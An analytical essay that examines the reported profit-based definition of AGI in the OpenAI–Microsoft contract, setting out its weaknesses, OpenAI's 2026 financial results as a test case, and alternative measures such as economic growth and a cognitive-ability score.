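A very capable system may earn its developer very little, because profit depends on the market as well as on the system's capability. Suppose customers would pay up to $60 billion a year for the work a system does, and it costs $20 billion a year to run. If OpenAI were the only supplier, it could make up to $40 billion a year, and at that rate it would reach $100 billion in two and a half years. If rivals offered an equally good system and pushed the price down to $21 billion a year, OpenAI would make only $1 billion a year from the same system, even if it kept every customer, and would need a century to reach $100 billion.

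Nadella expects the market to look more like the second case. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that open-source models would stop any closed model from taking the whole market, and the big winners would be the industries using AI rather than tech companies. Altman gave a related reason for dropping the profit caps that year. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he wrote that the capped-profit structure made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate. The profit test came out of that structure and also works best if one effort dominates.

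The best argument for a profit definition is that real AGI would be so valuable that $100 billion is a low bar. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek. Korinek estimates that AGI would make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion, given his assumptions about its market share. If competition wiped out 99% of that, about $309 billion would remain, three times the threshold. Such estimates are very speculative, and they assume that money keeps its usual meaning. OpenAI wrote that it "may be difficult to know what role money will play" after AGI, a view that is hard to reconcile with measuring AGI in dollars.

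Conversely, a company can make $100 billion without anything like AGI. Apple reported about $99.8 billion of net income for its 2022 financial year alone, mainly from selling phones. Learning Library's *Microsoft Sets $100B AGI Profit Benchmark*, a video summary, also names Amazon, Berkshire Hathaway and Microsoft among the companies whose cumulative profits have reached that much.

OpenAI can also make money in ordinary ways, such as advertising. It began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August it said the advertising business was on track for $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). If adverts earned $10 billion a year after costs, they would bring in $100 billion over a decade without the chatbot getting any smarter.

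This objection is much weaker if "sufficient AGI" also had to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because a chatbot full of adverts would then not qualify however much it earned. But a capable system that earned too little would still be excluded.

### Repaying investors first

The $100 billion threshold was based on what OpenAI owed rather than on what its systems could do. If Microsoft had invested half as much on the same terms, a system would have needed to earn only a little over $50 billion to count as AGI. The threshold was also due to rise each year, regardless of changes in the technology.

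The $100 billion figure makes more sense as a condition for repaying investors. In *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, Levine (2025) offers a "dumb simple model" in which investors hold claims on the company's future profits. If those claims are capped, then once the company has paid them in full, the investors have nothing left to collect and no obvious reason to keep special rights.

Levine took this logic to its conclusion in a November 2023 sketch of OpenAI's board paying off its investors, which Willison (2023) quoted. In the sketch, the investors wail but have "no legal recourse", because they accepted those terms. OpenAI's superintelligence then solves humanity's problems, nobody needs Microsoft products, and capitalism ends.

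The original AGI clause protected investors less than the arrangement in Levine's joke would, since the board could have declared AGI before they had received anything. Requiring that the technology be able to repay them provides most of the missing protection, but not all of it, because a system able to earn the money might never do so.

Levine also pointed out that Microsoft's $13 billion essentially gave it implicit control over OpenAI, so events might not unfold so simply (Fortune, 2023). Because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computing, Microsoft didn't have to wait passively to be paid. In practice, the two companies renegotiated their terms twice without OpenAI ever declaring AGI.

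The test is harder to defend as a safeguard. The Decoder describes the original clause as a way to stop potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. But a technology need not become too important for one company to control at the same time as it becomes able to repay that company's investment. A system might be able to break into well-defended computer networks years before anyone found a profitable product in it, and some dangerous abilities have no lawful market. Under the profit test, Microsoft could have kept its exclusive rights throughout. Thurrott thought the clause was "decidedly in Microsoft's favor" on commercial grounds, because OpenAI was losing money and couldn't shop around for a better cloud deal.

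However, according to the Wall Street Journal, only the end of Microsoft's exclusivity depended on the profit test. The board could limit Microsoft's access without meeting that test, and this power looks most like a safeguard. Ending exclusivity would have let OpenAI sell through Amazon or Google as well, which would have reduced Microsoft's control over the technology but done little to keep it from large companies.

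### Can anyone check it?

The usual defence of the profit test is that a contract needs something more measurable than the charter. Neowin and Molla, in *Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed on a definition of artificial general intelligence*, both suggested this. Neowin added that if OpenAI went public, anyone could use its quarterly profits to see how close it was to AGI.

That would be true if OpenAI had to earn the money first. But the reported test called for a forecast, which no quarterly report can settle. Nadella, whose company reportedly had to approve either the method or the result, didn't seem inclined to trust such forecasts. In a later interview, Patel asked him about AI companies' projections of $100 billion in revenue in 2027–28, and he answered that there were "all kinds of incentives" in the marketplace. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post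 on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads this answer as polite scepticism.

Even current figures are open to dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore notes was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributed the higher figure to counting the full value of sales through partners. Profit depends even more on accounting choices. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 but an adjusted operating margin of 15%. On revenue of $16.96 billion, that margin implies a profit of about $2.5 billion, so whether Anthropic made or lost money that quarter depends on which costs are excluded.

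So the test was less objective than its dollar figure makes it seem, but it may still have been an improvement on the charter's wording. Courts fairly often estimate future profits with the help of accountants and established methods, for example when one company sues another for lost business. They have no comparable practice for deciding whether a machine outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

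Steven Levy has defended the clause more broadly, saying it at least forced the companies to come up with a useful definition. That is a fair point about the two companies, but they kept the profit test secret, so it didn't clarify the term for anyone else until a reporter found it.

### 2026 as a trial case

OpenAI's 2026 results show how hard the test would have been to apply, though only as a thought experiment, because the caps that set the threshold no longer existed by then. Dina reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

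On October 6, less than a week after the quarter ended, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of those problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000 per result.

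OpenAI published the results on GitHub. One of the biggest was about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and Leech and colleagues give its practical use as "none". A model did work that would make a mathematician's career, but the work itself brought in no revenue. Mathematical research is a tiny part of the economy, so the results don't show that OpenAI had met the charter definition either, but they do show that a company's accounts can be a poor guide to what its models can do.

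The loss doesn't show that OpenAI would have failed the profit test. A company can lose money on systems that could be profitable by cutting prices to win customers or spending heavily on the next model. Dina cites Bloomberg's report that aggressive price cuts had helped OpenAI's revenue recover. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin also improved from −150% to −109% in one quarter. Someone arguing for OpenAI could extend that trend and predict that it would break even within three quarters, but Microsoft's side could respond that the loss had grown by $800 million even though revenue had risen by almost half.

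Investors were clearly optimistic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which makes sense only if buyers expect profits far above $100 billion. But they were paying partly for models that OpenAI hadn't built yet, while the reported test covered systems it had already developed. Even with no costs, the existing systems would have needed two years at $50 billion a year to bring in $100 billion, and OpenAI usually replaces its leading models sooner than that. Whether OpenAI could meet the test would therefore have depended on whether "systems" meant particular models or the whole line of products, which is unclear from the reported wording.

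### Measuring growth or cognitive ability instead

Nadella proposed a different measure in the February 2025 interview: "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." He used the figure loosely, also mentioning 5% after inflation for developed countries in the same answer. Patel pointed out that 10% growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would add $10 trillion a year, or a hundred times the profit threshold.

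Growth avoids one flaw of the profit test because it counts AI's benefits to everyone, including customers who pay very little. Its main weakness is that a system could match people at nearly everything for years before growth reached 10%. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology's economic effects depend on its spread through the economy, which takes decades. Nadella made a similar point when he told Patel that getting companies to change how they work would be "a real challenge".

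Growth can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did in 2021, when the world economy grew by about 6% while recovering from the pandemic. The proposal also suited Microsoft, because a clause that required 10% growth would almost certainly not have taken effect before the contract ran out in 2030.

The other option is to test the machine directly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten areas of ability from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and adapts tests designed for people. Each area counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

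Competition and accounting don't affect a score like this, and anyone can try the tasks on a system. But Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", and that the score doesn't directly predict automation. The score also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics in 2025, so a model that solved hundreds of open problems would score no higher in that area. A system with poor long-term memory would fall short of AGI even if it could do most paid work by keeping notes.

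*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the approach with a century of test construction and a precise comparison group, but finds that it doesn't specify whether performing tasks when prompted is enough. That gap could matter a great deal in a contract dispute, because OpenAI's system might pass every task with a person setting up each one, and Microsoft could reply that the charter requires "highly autonomous" systems.

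Narayanan and Kapoor would reject using any of these tests to fix a date because, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they think AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft needed a date anyway, and in October 2025 they left the expert panel to confirm one. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised the lack of published criteria. Without such criteria, the panel's verdict would have been even harder for outsiders to check than a profit forecast.
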